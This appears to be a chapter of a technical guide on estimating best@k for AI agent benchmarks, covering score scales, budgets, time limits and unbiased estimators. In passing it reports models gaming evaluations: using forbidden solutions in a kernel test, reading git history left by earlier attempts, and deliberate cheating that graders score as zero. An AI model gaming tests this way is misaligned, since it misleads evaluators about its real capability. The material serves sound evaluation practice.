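Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 thirty times on each automated test of AI research ability and in most cases reported the best score. The tests were meant to show whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, a level at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. A review had found problems such as grading failures and wrongly formatted submissions, but Anthropic argues that these don't change the overall picture when it checks all thirty attempts for failures and mostly reports the maximum. The model also sometimes kept working on a finished solution until it introduced a bug, which lowers the mean but is weak evidence of what the model can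 do.

This argument applies only to errors that lower a score. The same review found that the model had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, and taking the maximum would select a forbidden solution if it had the highest score.

High best scores did not settle the question either. Opus 4.6 passed most of the thresholds, so Anthropic could no longer use the tests to rule out the capability and relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. After follow-up questions, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. By September 2026, newer models had exceeded the best human results on many of these tests, and Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

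On the RNA task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts and set two thresholds for the mean score, the 75th percentile of 57 human participants and the best participant's score. When the model predicted the scores of unseen sequences, its mean passed the lower threshold and one attempt beat the best human. This is notable because the best human score is itself the maximum over 57 people. The system card calls the task an "early indicator, necessary but insufficient" of the ability to design new biological sequences. A single excellent attempt is a reason to investigate, but a high mean suggests that a user could get good results without many retries.

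Best scores can also stop distinguishing between models. In each attempt at the RNA task, the model proposes several sequences, and Anthropic used to report only the best one's score. It now emphasizes their median score, which it found distinguishes recent models better.

For its network attack, AISI charts the average of ten runs with the range from worst to best, and for some models only the best attempt. The step counts gave some warning that a model might soon complete the attack. AISI found that the best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of the same model then did so in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a second attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 runs. The average would also have given a warning, since it had risen from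 1.7 steps to 9.8 in eighteen months at a fixed budget, but the best run showed that a single attempt could already get much further.

A low best score is much weaker evidence than a high one. If a model produces a dangerous result in 1% of attempts, thirty attempts will miss it 74% of the time and eight will miss it 92%. An attacker willing to make several hundred attempts would probably find it.

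### Letting an expert choose at every step

Running enough whole attempts to catch a rare success can be impractical. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, finding a success takes 10,000 attempts on average, and each may last hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method called expert best-of-N for tasks where an agent gets stuck. At each step the model generates several candidates for its next action, and the evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress, which the agent then carries out.

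Despite the name, this is very different from best@k. Best@k compares finished attempts that the agent made without help, whereas here the expert corrects the agent's course before a bad step can ruin the rest of the attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps and half of the model's candidates at each step are good. A whole attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, so ten attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success. If the model instead writes the same 100 actions as ten candidates per step, and an expert who always recognizes a good action chooses among them, the chance of success is about 99%.

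The method is meant to correct for this by measuring the expert's help in bits. Picking the first candidate on the list counts as at least one bit of help, and picking a later one counts as more. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would succeed alone.

The estimate is flawed because even an easy step adds a bit, which halves it. An agent that gets ten easy steps right every time would have an estimated chance of success below 0.1%. Adding a trivial last step, such as printing a line of text, would halve the estimate again without making the task noticeably harder. An easy task with many steps can therefore have the same number of bits as a short, hard one, so no formula can reliably convert bits into a chance of success.

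Other researchers tried the method on ten small tasks and found that its estimates bore little relation to the agents' actual success rates. The estimate was 5% for a debugging task that the agent solved in 30% of runs, and it rounded to zero for a task about marathon pace that the agent solved in 20% of runs. The researchers proposed that the expert should instead count how many candidates at each step would make progress, which gives a success rate for every step. This raised the estimate to 29.8% for the debugging task, but only to 8.2% for the marathon task.

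## Setting the score scale, the number of attempts and the budget

An evaluator should fix the score scale, the rules for attempts and the budget before the first run. Each of them can change best@k, and someone who has already seen the scores could pick the settings that favour one agent. The evaluator should also fix k in advance, because in the earlier comparison of agents C and D, the lead changed twice between one attempt and a hundred. k should match the number of attempts a user would realistically make, so a user who would make four needs best@4.

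NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, makes designing the protocol the first step of running an evaluation. Under the guide, evaluators who later change the protocol should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Agents are formally outside the guide's scope, but it says many of its practices also apply to them.

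### Baselines and ceilings

Results come in units such as seconds, dollars or prediction error, so a benchmark needs a common scale before it can average them. The usual formula is

score = (r − b) / (c − b)

where r is the raw result, b is the baseline and c is the ceiling. Cole and colleagues then clip the score, which means that they raise anything below 0 to 0 and lower anything above 1 to 1. In their aircraft task, the starting design earns a raw reward of 0.227 and the ceiling is 1. A design with a reward of 0.70 therefore scores 0.473 / 0.773, or 0.61.

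In one task, agents reconstruct machine parts from drawings. The baseline is 0.098, the reward for copying a public example, so an agent gains nothing by copying.

The ceiling is harder to set, since nobody knows the best possible result of most open-ended tasks. OWE-Bench uses five kinds.

| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Solving every chess puzzle |
| Estimated engineering limit | 6 | Closing 95% of the gap to an estimated 20.5-fold speedup of a chemistry program |
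| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete building that costs 0.37% less than the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Drawing graphics with 6.64 times fewer instructions, according to a model of an efficient program |
| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | An aircraft score of 100 points, calibrated on reference designs |

A score of 0.5 means something different on each task. The model used to set the graphics ceiling gives a possible reduction in instructions by a factor of 3.7 to 8.3, so another evaluator could reasonably have chosen a different ceiling. Cole and colleagues warn that some ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others. Doubling the distance between a task's baseline and ceiling would halve every unclipped score on that task and halve the task's weight in the average.

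Most of the tasks with an estimated engineering limit also use a curved scale, on which each halving of the remaining gap to the limit adds 0.23 to the score, so going from 50% to 75% of the way adds as much as the first 50%. This gives more weight to late progress, which an agent may make only in its best attempts.

### Scoring below the baseline

Clipping at the baseline treats a near miss and a complete failure alike. *AI4AI-Bench* avoids this by giving 0 to a model that has learned nothing about the task, 0.1 to the result of the training algorithm the agent was asked to improve, and 1 to the theoretical optimum. Two straight lines join these points:

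- Up to the baseline, score = 0.1 × (φ(x) − φ₀) / (φ_b − φ₀).
- Above the baseline, score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ* − φ_b).

Here x is the measured result, and φ₀, φ_b and φ* are the values of φ for the uninformative model, the baseline and the optimum. The progress coordinate φ turns each metric into a quantity that rises evenly with quality. It leaves a success rate unchanged, reverses the sign of a prediction error and takes the negative logarithm of a perplexity. In a task on removing weights from a language model, the original method left a perplexity of 53.4 and one agent reached 16.2. The agent closed 30% of the logarithmic distance to the optimum (71% of the raw distance), so its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37.

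Of the 290 results in *AI4AI-Bench*, 124 were worse than the baseline. Only 19 of these scored 0, because they produced no usable model. Clipping scores at the baseline would have given all 124 a 0.

For best@k, the part of the scale below the baseline matters mainly when an agent is weak. Once one attempt beats the baseline, attempts that fall short of it don't affect the best score. On six of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks, the model Inkling never beat the baseline, so its best of eight is 0 regardless of how close it came.

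If the top of the scale is a theoretical optimum, real results may fall within a narrow band. In a task on averaging the weights of several image models, every submission that produced a model scored between 0.117 and 0.143. Scores in a task on training a model to solve puzzles ran from 0 to 1. If an evaluator repeated the runs and averaged best@k over all ten tasks, the puzzle task could move the average by up to 0.1, while the weight-averaging task could move it by about 0.003 if its scores stayed in the same band. Before settling on a scale, it is worth making a few trial runs to see how much of the range each task uses.

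### Clipping and coarse rubrics

Clipping at the ceiling is more damaging for best@k because it removes differences between the best attempts. Suppose one agent's three attempts would score 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1 without clipping, and another's would score 0.6, 1.2 and 1.9. After clipping, both agents score 0.6, 1 and 1, so both have a best@3 of 1.

One OWE-Bench task asks the agent to rearrange a program so that it loads fewer pages of memory at startup. The reward reaches its cap when the saving is 40%. In a follow-up test, all 48 of GPT-6.1 Sol's full-length runs reached the cap on the cases the agent could see, but they averaged 0.82 on the hidden cases. Because clipping can give the same score to attempts of different quality, Cole and colleagues use the reward before normalization when they rank attempts by development score.

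An evaluator should store the raw results and report how many attempts reached the ceiling. Removing the upper limit preserves the differences between the best results, but then one extreme result can dominate the average unless the scale is logarithmic. It also helps to choose tasks on which current agents score well below the ceiling. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a leading agent's average over three attempts was already two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling. The remaining tasks are unusually hard, so the scores don't measure performance on ordinary engineering work.

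Rubric scores can reach their maximum even sooner. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to research questions on the web and write reports. They first had a language model grade each criterion as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). About half of all scores were near 1, which made good reports very hard to tell from poor ones. The researchers suspect that the grader was too generous because it had nothing to compare each report with.

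Best@k is of little use on a scale where half of all attempts get the top score of 1. If each attempt has an even chance of scoring 1, best@2 averages at least 0.75, best@4 at least 0.94 and best@8 at least 0.996, whatever the quality of the reports. If instead the same half of the tasks always score 1, extra attempts can't raise the score on those tasks, even when one report is much better than the others.

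Xie and colleagues next compared each candidate report with a reference report written by a stronger model and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. Nearly every candidate lost, so the scores fell close to 0. In their final design, the grader reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted sum of these scores gives each report a total between 0 and 1, and the final score is the candidate's total divided by the sum of both totals. A candidate with 0.6 against a reference with 0.8 scores 0.43, and a score above 0.5 means the candidate beat the reference.

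This restores the differences between reports, though on a compressed scale. If the reference scores 0.8, a perfect report scores only 0.56. For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues convert the result into five levels and give full marks to everything from 0.5 up. That may suit a model that seldom beats the reference, but an evaluator calculating best@k should keep the continuous score, because otherwise all reports scoring 0.5 or more would again get the same mark.

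### Keeping attempts separate and comparable

Every attempt should start from a clean copy of the environment, without files, notes, cached data or memory from earlier attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the record of changes to a project's files) left by earlier attempts. If each attempt can build on the one before, eight attempts are closer to one long attempt with eight times the budget, and the highest score does not estimate best@8.

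Problems that affect several attempts at once can also lower the result. If eight attempts share a server that runs out of memory, all eight may fail together. Their scores then provide only about as much evidence as a single attempt.

The computing resources available to an agent can affect its score even when nothing leaks between attempts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Under the strictest, the system stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the memory listed for the task, and 5.8% of runs failed for infrastructure reasons. With no limit, 0.5% failed for those reasons, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

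Providing up to about three times the listed resources mostly prevented crashes, and the change in score was within the noise. Resources beyond that let the agent try approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running memory-hungry tests. A generous limit can raise an agent's best result as well as make its runs more stable. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the run. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, although it didn't measure this. Alternating runs between agents keeps any such variation from affecting only one of them.

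NAAIMES says that graders and rubrics should always be the same for every model, but that prompts may differ if the goal is to measure each model's best performance. But within one agent's set of attempts, the prompt has to stay fixed. If an evaluator improves it after the third attempt, the later attempts test a different agent. Evaluators should tune the prompt in separate runs that don't count towards the result.

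### Crashed and invalid runs

The treatment of a failed run should depend on why it failed. If the agent submits a broken file, that is part of its performance, so the attempt should stay in the set and receive the lowest score. Cole and colleagues do this, and they also give zero to attempts whose submitted result depends on deliberate cheating. If a power cut or a fault at the model's provider stops a run, the evaluator can repeat the run.

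Excluding an agent's own failed attempts inflates best@k. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on half of its attempts and submits an invalid file on the other half. Counting the invalid files as 0 gives a best@2 of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, while excluding them gives 0.80.

Repeating runs is risky for a similar reason. An evaluator who looks harder for technical faults in low-scoring runs, and repeats the runs where they find them, is giving the agent extra attempts. In one of Cole and colleagues' experiments, an outage stopped 49 runs midway. They ran the whole block again, under a rule they had written before seeing any scores.

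In *AI4AI-Bench*, eight of the 19 zeros came from agents that left no usable code. The other eleven came from agents whose code started its training run but never saved a valid model. The submitted code caused those failures. They might look like technical faults, but the runs ended normally.

### When attempts land on the same idea

Independent attempts don't influence each other, but they can still be similar. If an agent has a 90% chance of choosing a particular method on each attempt, the chance that at least one attempt uses a different method is 27% for three attempts and 57% for eight. If the usual method can't score any higher, best@k therefore rises slowly as attempts are added.

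Garikaparthi and colleagues saw similar ideas recur across runs in *ResearchGym*. Cole and colleagues reported that 132 of the 180 ideas that agents found on the web and used in their final work also appeared in the same model's runs without web access.

Before each new attempt, an evaluator could tell the agent what it has already tried and ask for something different. This may well produce a better result, but it measures search with memory and should be reported under a different name. Best@k is supposed to measure how much an agent gains from starting afresh, and a small gain is a valid finding.

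### How many attempts to pay for

The number of attempts, n, must be at least k. At list prices, eight attempts at each of the 26 OWE-Bench tasks cost about $21,900 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $285 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, not counting hardware. One attempt at every task takes up to 257 hours of agent time in total.

With a fixed number of runs, an evaluator has to choose between more attempts per task and more tasks. Cole and colleagues found that scores varied far more between tasks than between attempts at the same task. Allowing for the variation between attempts changed the margins of error on their average scores by at most 0.3 points. So once every task has enough attempts for the chosen k, it makes sense to spend the rest of the budget on more tasks. Only more attempts at a task can make a claim about that single task more reliable.

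### Comparing agents at equal cost

Two agents with the same k may use very different amounts of money. The table shows five of the fourteen models in OWE-Bench.

| Model | Mean score | Best of 8 | Cost of one attempt | Cost of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6 | 68.3 | $105.08 | $841 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2 | 58.3 | $234.63 | $1,877 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6 | 58.4 | $75.70 | $606 |
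| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2 | 57.1 | $52.12 | $417 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4 | 23.4 | $1.37 | $11 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have almost the same best-of-eight score, but Astra's eight attempts cost three times as much. The software around the model, called the scaffold, can make an even larger difference to cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed each model's pass rate by no more than 8 percentage points.

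To compare agents at equal cost, an evaluator sets a budget and divides it by each agent's cost per attempt, rounding down to get that agent's k. One attempt with Astra costs $235, which pays for four with Sol. The published table doesn't include Sol's best of four, but the other figures give a lower bound. Going from one attempt to eight adds 15.9 points to Sol's score, and each further attempt adds no more on average than the one before, so the first three extra attempts must add at least three-sevenths of the gain. Sol's best of four is therefore at least 48.0, compared with 44.2 for a single attempt by Astra. This puts Sol ahead at equal cost, although Astra is slightly ahead at equal k. The equal-cost comparison assumes that someone can identify the best of Sol's four attempts.

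The method works only up to the number of attempts actually run. Eight attempts by Claude Fable 5.2 cost as much as about 600 by DeepSeek, and eight runs are too few to estimate best@600. Plotting each agent's best@k against total cost, with each line ending at the number of attempts run, shows where a fair comparison is possible.

Models can rank differently depending on whether the budget is measured in money, tokens or time. Astra uses 89 million tokens per attempt and Fable 5.2 uses 211 million, yet Astra costs more than twice as much. When Cole and colleagues ran six models with different time limits, Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached. Sol scored highest at every cost from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt, and DeepSeek scored highest at lower costs.

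Price matters most to a paying user, but prices change, and list prices leave out the cost of hardware. On the seven tasks that provide a graphics processor (GPU), models used between 51 and 714 GPU-hours in total. Token counts stay valid when prices change, but they aren't always comparable, because some scaffolds resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. *AI4AI-Bench* counts only output tokens for this reason. Time is a useful measure for a user with a deadline, although it also depends on the speed of the provider's servers.

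### One long run or two short ones

A fixed budget can pay for a few long attempts or many short ones. Cole and colleagues compared these options on five tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model had either one run with the full time limit or two separate runs with half the limit each. Of the two short runs, the one with the higher development score was submitted. They repeated both arrangements 48 times for each model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs. Together, the two short runs took about as many hours as the long one and cost between 0.80 and 1.23 times as much, depending on the model and task.

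A single full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the better of two half-length runs (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 7.2). One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run, and choosing the better of two recovered only 4.0 of those points. When the better short run was chosen by its hidden score, the long run still scored 3.4 points higher. This last comparison is the relevant one for best@k because it compares best@2 at half the time per run with best@1 at the full time.

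The table gives each result in points relative to the full-length run, averaged over the two models.

| Task | One half-length run | Better of two by development score | Better of two in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to handle long texts | −17.8 | −12.7 | −12.0 |
| Concrete buildings | −9.8 | −7.0 | −5.1 |
| Aircraft design | −14.1 | −8.1 | −5.2 |
| Filling gaps in satellite images | −1.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
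| Rearranging a program in memory | −5.5 | −0.1 | +3.4 |

Whether two short runs beat one full-length run depends on how much halving the time limit lowers the score. On the last two tasks it lowered the score only a little, and the better of the two short runs, chosen in hindsight, scored slightly higher than the full-length run. On the first three, the score fell too far for a second attempt to make up the difference.

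Longer runs may not always be better. On the concrete and memory tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run but only 2 in the last. At some point another hour must improve the result less than a new attempt would, but the experiment didn't test longer limits or more than two runs. The best split may also depend on the agent. Cole and colleagues note that, in RE-Bench, some agents did better with many half-hour attempts and others with fewer attempts of two hours each. To get each agent's best result for a given budget, an evaluator should try several splits in advance.

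### How a stated time limit changes the result

The time limit stated in an agent's instructions can affect its score even if the agent never reaches it. In the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four. In a task on forecasting storm surges, the gain was 7.1 points. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 aircraft runs with an eight-hour limit finished within four hours.

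The run records suggest why. On most tasks, Opus read the deadline in its first or second step and stopped when too little time remained for another change and a full check. In the aircraft task, it had twelve test flights and usually submitted its design soon after the last one. It used up the flights in a median of 51 minutes with the four-hour limit and 79 minutes with the eight-hour limit. With a sixteen-hour limit, it spaced them much further apart, worked for an average of 8.9 hours instead of 2.5, and gained another 10.8 points.

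Other agents don't respond this way. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen, and its score hardly changed. GPT-6.1 Sol tends to keep working until time runs out. As a result, the choice of limit can change which model leads. These are average scores over all 26 tasks, with four attempts per task at the shorter limits and eight at the full one:

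| Model | 1/32 of the limit | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |

Astra would have scored 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at one-eighth of the time limit, but 10.4 points behind at the full limit. Reports of best@k scores should therefore include both the stated limit and the time the agent actually used. Attempts made under different stated limits shouldn't go into the same set, even if they all finished early.

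## Calculating best@k from a set of runs

Once a grader has scored n attempts at a task, a weighted average of the scores estimates best@k for any k up to n. Averaging these estimates over all tasks gives the benchmark's best@k.

### Weighting the sorted scores

The estimate is the average highest score over every possible set of k attempts chosen from the n. There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Nobody has to list them, because sorting the scores from lowest to highest shows how often each one comes out on top. The i-th lowest score, sᵢ, is the highest in a set if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it. That is true of C(i − 1, k − 1) sets, so

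best@k ≈ Σ sᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), for i from k to n

Equal scores can go in any order. In the five-score example with k = 3, there are ten sets of three scores. The score 0.90 is the highest in C(4, 2) = 6 of them, 0.60 in C(3, 2) = 3 and 0.30 in C(2, 2) = 1. The two lowest scores are never the highest in a set, so their weight is zero. The table gives the weights for every k.

| Score | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
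|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Estimate** | **0.42** | **0.62** | **0.75** | **0.84** | **0.90** |

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proposed this estimator for reporting hyperparameter searches. It is unbiased, meaning that if an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, the estimates would average out to the true best@k. This is because any k of the n attempts are k independent attempts, so their highest score equals best@k on average, and averaging over many such sets doesn't change that. The overlap between sets affects only how much the estimate varies.

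The formula can fail on a computer because C(n, k) grows very fast. For 10,000 attempts and k = 1,000 it has more than 1,400 digits, while standard floating-point numbers stop at about 308. Walder and Karkhanis avoid the problem by cancelling common factors first, which turns the weight of sᵢ into a product of small fractions:

weight of sᵢ = k / (n − k + 1) × Π (i − j) / (n − j + 1), for j from 1 to k − 1

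It is even easier to start from the top. The highest score has a weight of k/n, the chance that a random set of k includes it, and each weight below follows from the one above:

```
sort the scores so that s[1] ≤ s[2] ≤ ... ≤ s[n]
weight = k / n
total = 0
for i = n down to k:
    total = total + weight × s[i]
    if i > k:
        weight = weight × (i − k) / (i − 1)
return total
```

For the five scores and k = 3, the weights are 3/5 = 0.6, then 0.6 × 2/4 = 0.3, then 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1.

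Some evaluators draw sets at random instead. *Vector Policy Optimization* defines its best@k as the highest score in a random set of k from 30 candidate answers. At k = 10 there are about 30 million possible sets, and the formula covers all of them without adding random noise. Neither method corrects for attempts that aren't independent. Some models in that paper write three answers in a row and can see the earlier ones when writing the later ones, so the highest score among their candidates isn't strictly best@k.

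### The other measures from the same runs

The other three measures can be calculated by similar counting. Here c is the number of attempts that pass. With a pass mark of 0.5, c is 2 in the example.

| Measure | Estimate from n attempts | Five scores, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| best@k | Σ sᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) | 0.75 |
| worst@k | Σ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k) | 0.15 |
| pass@k | 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 |
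| pass^k | C(c, k) / C(n, k) | 0/10 = 0 |

Worst@k uses the best@k weights in reverse order, so the lowest score gets 0.6, the next 0.3 and the middle one 0.1. The same function can calculate worst@k if you negate every score first and then negate the result.

The pass^3 of 0 means only that no three of these five attempts all passed. If the agent's true pass rate were 0.4, its true pass^3 would be 0.4³ = 0.064. Milletarì and Kundu show that applying this formula to the observed pass rate overstates pass^k on average, because it can count the same successful attempt more than once. The matching formula for pass@3 gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 instead of 0.9, and it understates pass@3 on average.

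### Drawing the same attempt more than once

A version of the shortcut for graded scores predates the unbiased estimator. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues in effect draw k scores with replacement, so the same attempt can appear more than once in a set. The weight of sᵢ is (i/n)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/n)ᵏ. For the five scores and k = 3, the weights are 1, 7, 19, 37 and 61 out of 125, which gives 0.674 instead of 0.75.

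An evaluator could get nearly the same number by bootstrapping, which treats the observed scores as if they were the whole population. The evaluator draws k scores with replacement, records the highest, repeats this thousands of times and averages the recorded scores. The formula gives the exact average directly.

The estimate is too low because a set with repeats contains fewer than k different attempts. At k = 5, about a third of the sets don't include the 0.90. Tang and colleagues prove that for k above 1 this estimator is too low on average whenever the scores can vary. The error can change a ranking. Suppose another agent scores 0.70 on all five attempts, so both estimators give it a best@3 of 0.70. The unbiased estimator puts the first agent ahead, at 0.75, but the estimator that allows repeats puts it behind, at 0.674. In a simulation based on real training results, Tang and colleagues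 found a similar reversal between two kinds of neural network. With 25 runs and k between 20 and 25, the average estimate put the wrong network ahead.

### Bias against noise

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any single evaluation. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared three estimators by their bias, their variance and their mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Two were the unbiased estimator and the one that draws with replacement. The third also allows repeats but counts each combination once, whatever the order, which gives sets with many repeats more influence. These are their estimates for the five scores:

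| Estimator | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| With replacement | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Repeats allowed, order ignored | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The simulation used a pool of 10,000 scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The true expected maximum for each k from 1 to 30 came from drawing 50,000 sets of k scores. All three estimators were then applied to 10,000 simulated evaluations of 30 runs each. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and the third estimator had the lowest variance but the largest bias. The estimator that draws with replacement had the lowest mean squared error, and the differences between the estimators grew with k.

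Dodge and colleagues also tested how often each estimator picks the wrong model. They trained a convolutional neural network and a simpler linear model 100 times each, with different hyperparameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. With all 100 runs, every estimator put the convolutional network ahead. They then drew smaller samples of 15 to 30 runs per model, 50,000 times for each size, and counted how often the linear model came out ahead. The unbiased estimator made this mistake most often, and they recommend drawing with replacement.

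The test always set k equal to n, so that result applies only to that case. The unbiased estimate is then the highest score, while the other two estimators also give some weight to lower scores, which makes them steadier.

Agent evaluations with three to eight attempts also often set k equal to n, so the warning applies to results on a single task. It mostly doesn't apply to an average over many tasks, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose scores on every task are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an evaluator estimates best@8 from eight attempts. On one task, the root-mean-square error is 6.1 points for the unbiased estimator and 5.6 for drawing with replacement. For the average score over 26 tasks, the errors are 1.2 and 2.6 points respectively, and nearly all of the 2.6 is bias.

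The bias also doesn't cancel when comparing agents unless their scores vary equally. In the same setting, drawing with replacement would lower the estimate by 1.2 points for an agent with a standard deviation of 5 and by 3.6 points for one with a standard deviation of 15. Best@k is supposed to reward occasional excellent results, and drawing with replacement reduces that reward. The unbiased estimator is better for benchmark averages.

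The best way to reduce the noise is to run more than k attempts. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of four attempts is an unbiased estimate of best@4, with a typical error of 7.0 points. Running eight attempts and averaging the highest score from each of the 70 possible sets of four lowers the error to 4.7. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on language models that don't write strictly from left to right, concludes that two to four times k samples are enough for a stable pass@k. This is a reasonable target for best@k too, though few evaluators of long agent tasks can afford it. With a budget for eight attempts, best@4 is a safer main figure to report than best@8 if either would suit the users.

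### Why k can't exceed n

When k is larger than n, no unbiased estimate exists. With a single pass-or-fail attempt, for example, an estimator can return one number, a, after a failure and another, b, after a pass. If the agent passes with probability p, the estimator's average is a + (b − a)p, which is linear in p. Pass@2 is 2p − p², which is not linear, so no choice of a and b matches it for every p.

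More generally, the average of any estimator based on n pass-or-fail attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, whereas pass@k is a polynomial of degree k. The proof by Walder and Karkhanis mentioned earlier uses this fact, which Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1950. Because pass-or-fail results are a special case of graded scores, best@k also has no unbiased estimator that works in general with fewer than k attempts.

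Adding tasks doesn't get around this. Singh and Singh (2026) show in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if every task has n attempts, the average pass@k for k above n can't be determined even with unlimited tasks. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem for four combinations of model and benchmark, they examined what an evaluator could have concluded from only 16 attempts per problem. The chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst.

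An evaluator can still make a forecast by assuming a shape for the scores. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests several such methods by forecasting pass@k from budgets of 10 to 1,000 samples and checking the forecasts against 10,000 samples. One common method, which fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, often predicted pass rates above 100%. Another, which assumes that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, consistently gave forecasts that were too low for large k. Singh and Singh recommend reporting such forecasts separately from direct estimates, with the range of values the data allow.

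### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

Evaluators often use the bootstrap to put a confidence interval around a result. In the percentile version, they draw n scores with replacement from the n they have, recalculate the result, repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

This works badly for a maximum because every redrawn set contains only scores that the agent has already produced. The upper end of the interval can never exceed the highest of those scores, even though a new attempt might. For best@5 in the five-score example, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90. Its upper end equals the estimate, so the interval excludes the possibility that the agent's true best@5 is higher.

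The true best@k is often above the highest observed score, which a bootstrap interval cannot exceed. If scores follow a normal distribution and an evaluator makes eight attempts, the highest score falls below the true best@8 about 53% of the time. The whole interval is then too low, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value less than half the time.

Running more attempts than k helps in estimating best@k, but perhaps less than expected. Tang and colleagues simulated evaluations with 50 runs each and built 95% intervals with 5,000 redraws. By k = 20, only about 70% of the intervals contained the true value.

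The bootstrap is also misleading when an agent scores the same on every attempt, because the interval then has no width. Milletarì and Kundu point out the same problem with their error formula for pass@k. An agent that fails all 20 attempts gets a standard error of zero, although its true pass rate may well be above zero.

### Uncertainty over runs and over tasks

A benchmark result can support a claim about the benchmark's own tasks or about similar tasks in general. More attempts can make a claim about the benchmark's own tasks as precise as the budget allows. A claim about similar tasks has a different margin of error because it also depends on which tasks the designers happened to include, and more attempts can't remove that uncertainty.

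Milletarì and Kundu put both parts into one formula. For the average score over M independently chosen tasks,

variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance from runs) / M

The variance from runs shrinks as the number of attempts per task grows, while the variance between tasks stays the same. In simulated pass-or-fail results for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, the average pass rate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.073. Treating all 400 attempts as if they came from separate tasks gave a standard error of 0.025, which is 2.9 times too small. That incorrect figure also kept shrinking as the number of attempts grew, although there were still only 20 tasks.

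The standard error of the average best@k across M tasks is the standard deviation of the M per-task estimates divided by the square root of M. It covers both the differences between tasks and the noise from the runs, because that noise also spreads the estimates apart. For example, if the best@8 estimates for 26 tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 5.9 points. In the earlier example, noise from the runs alone would give only 1.2 points.

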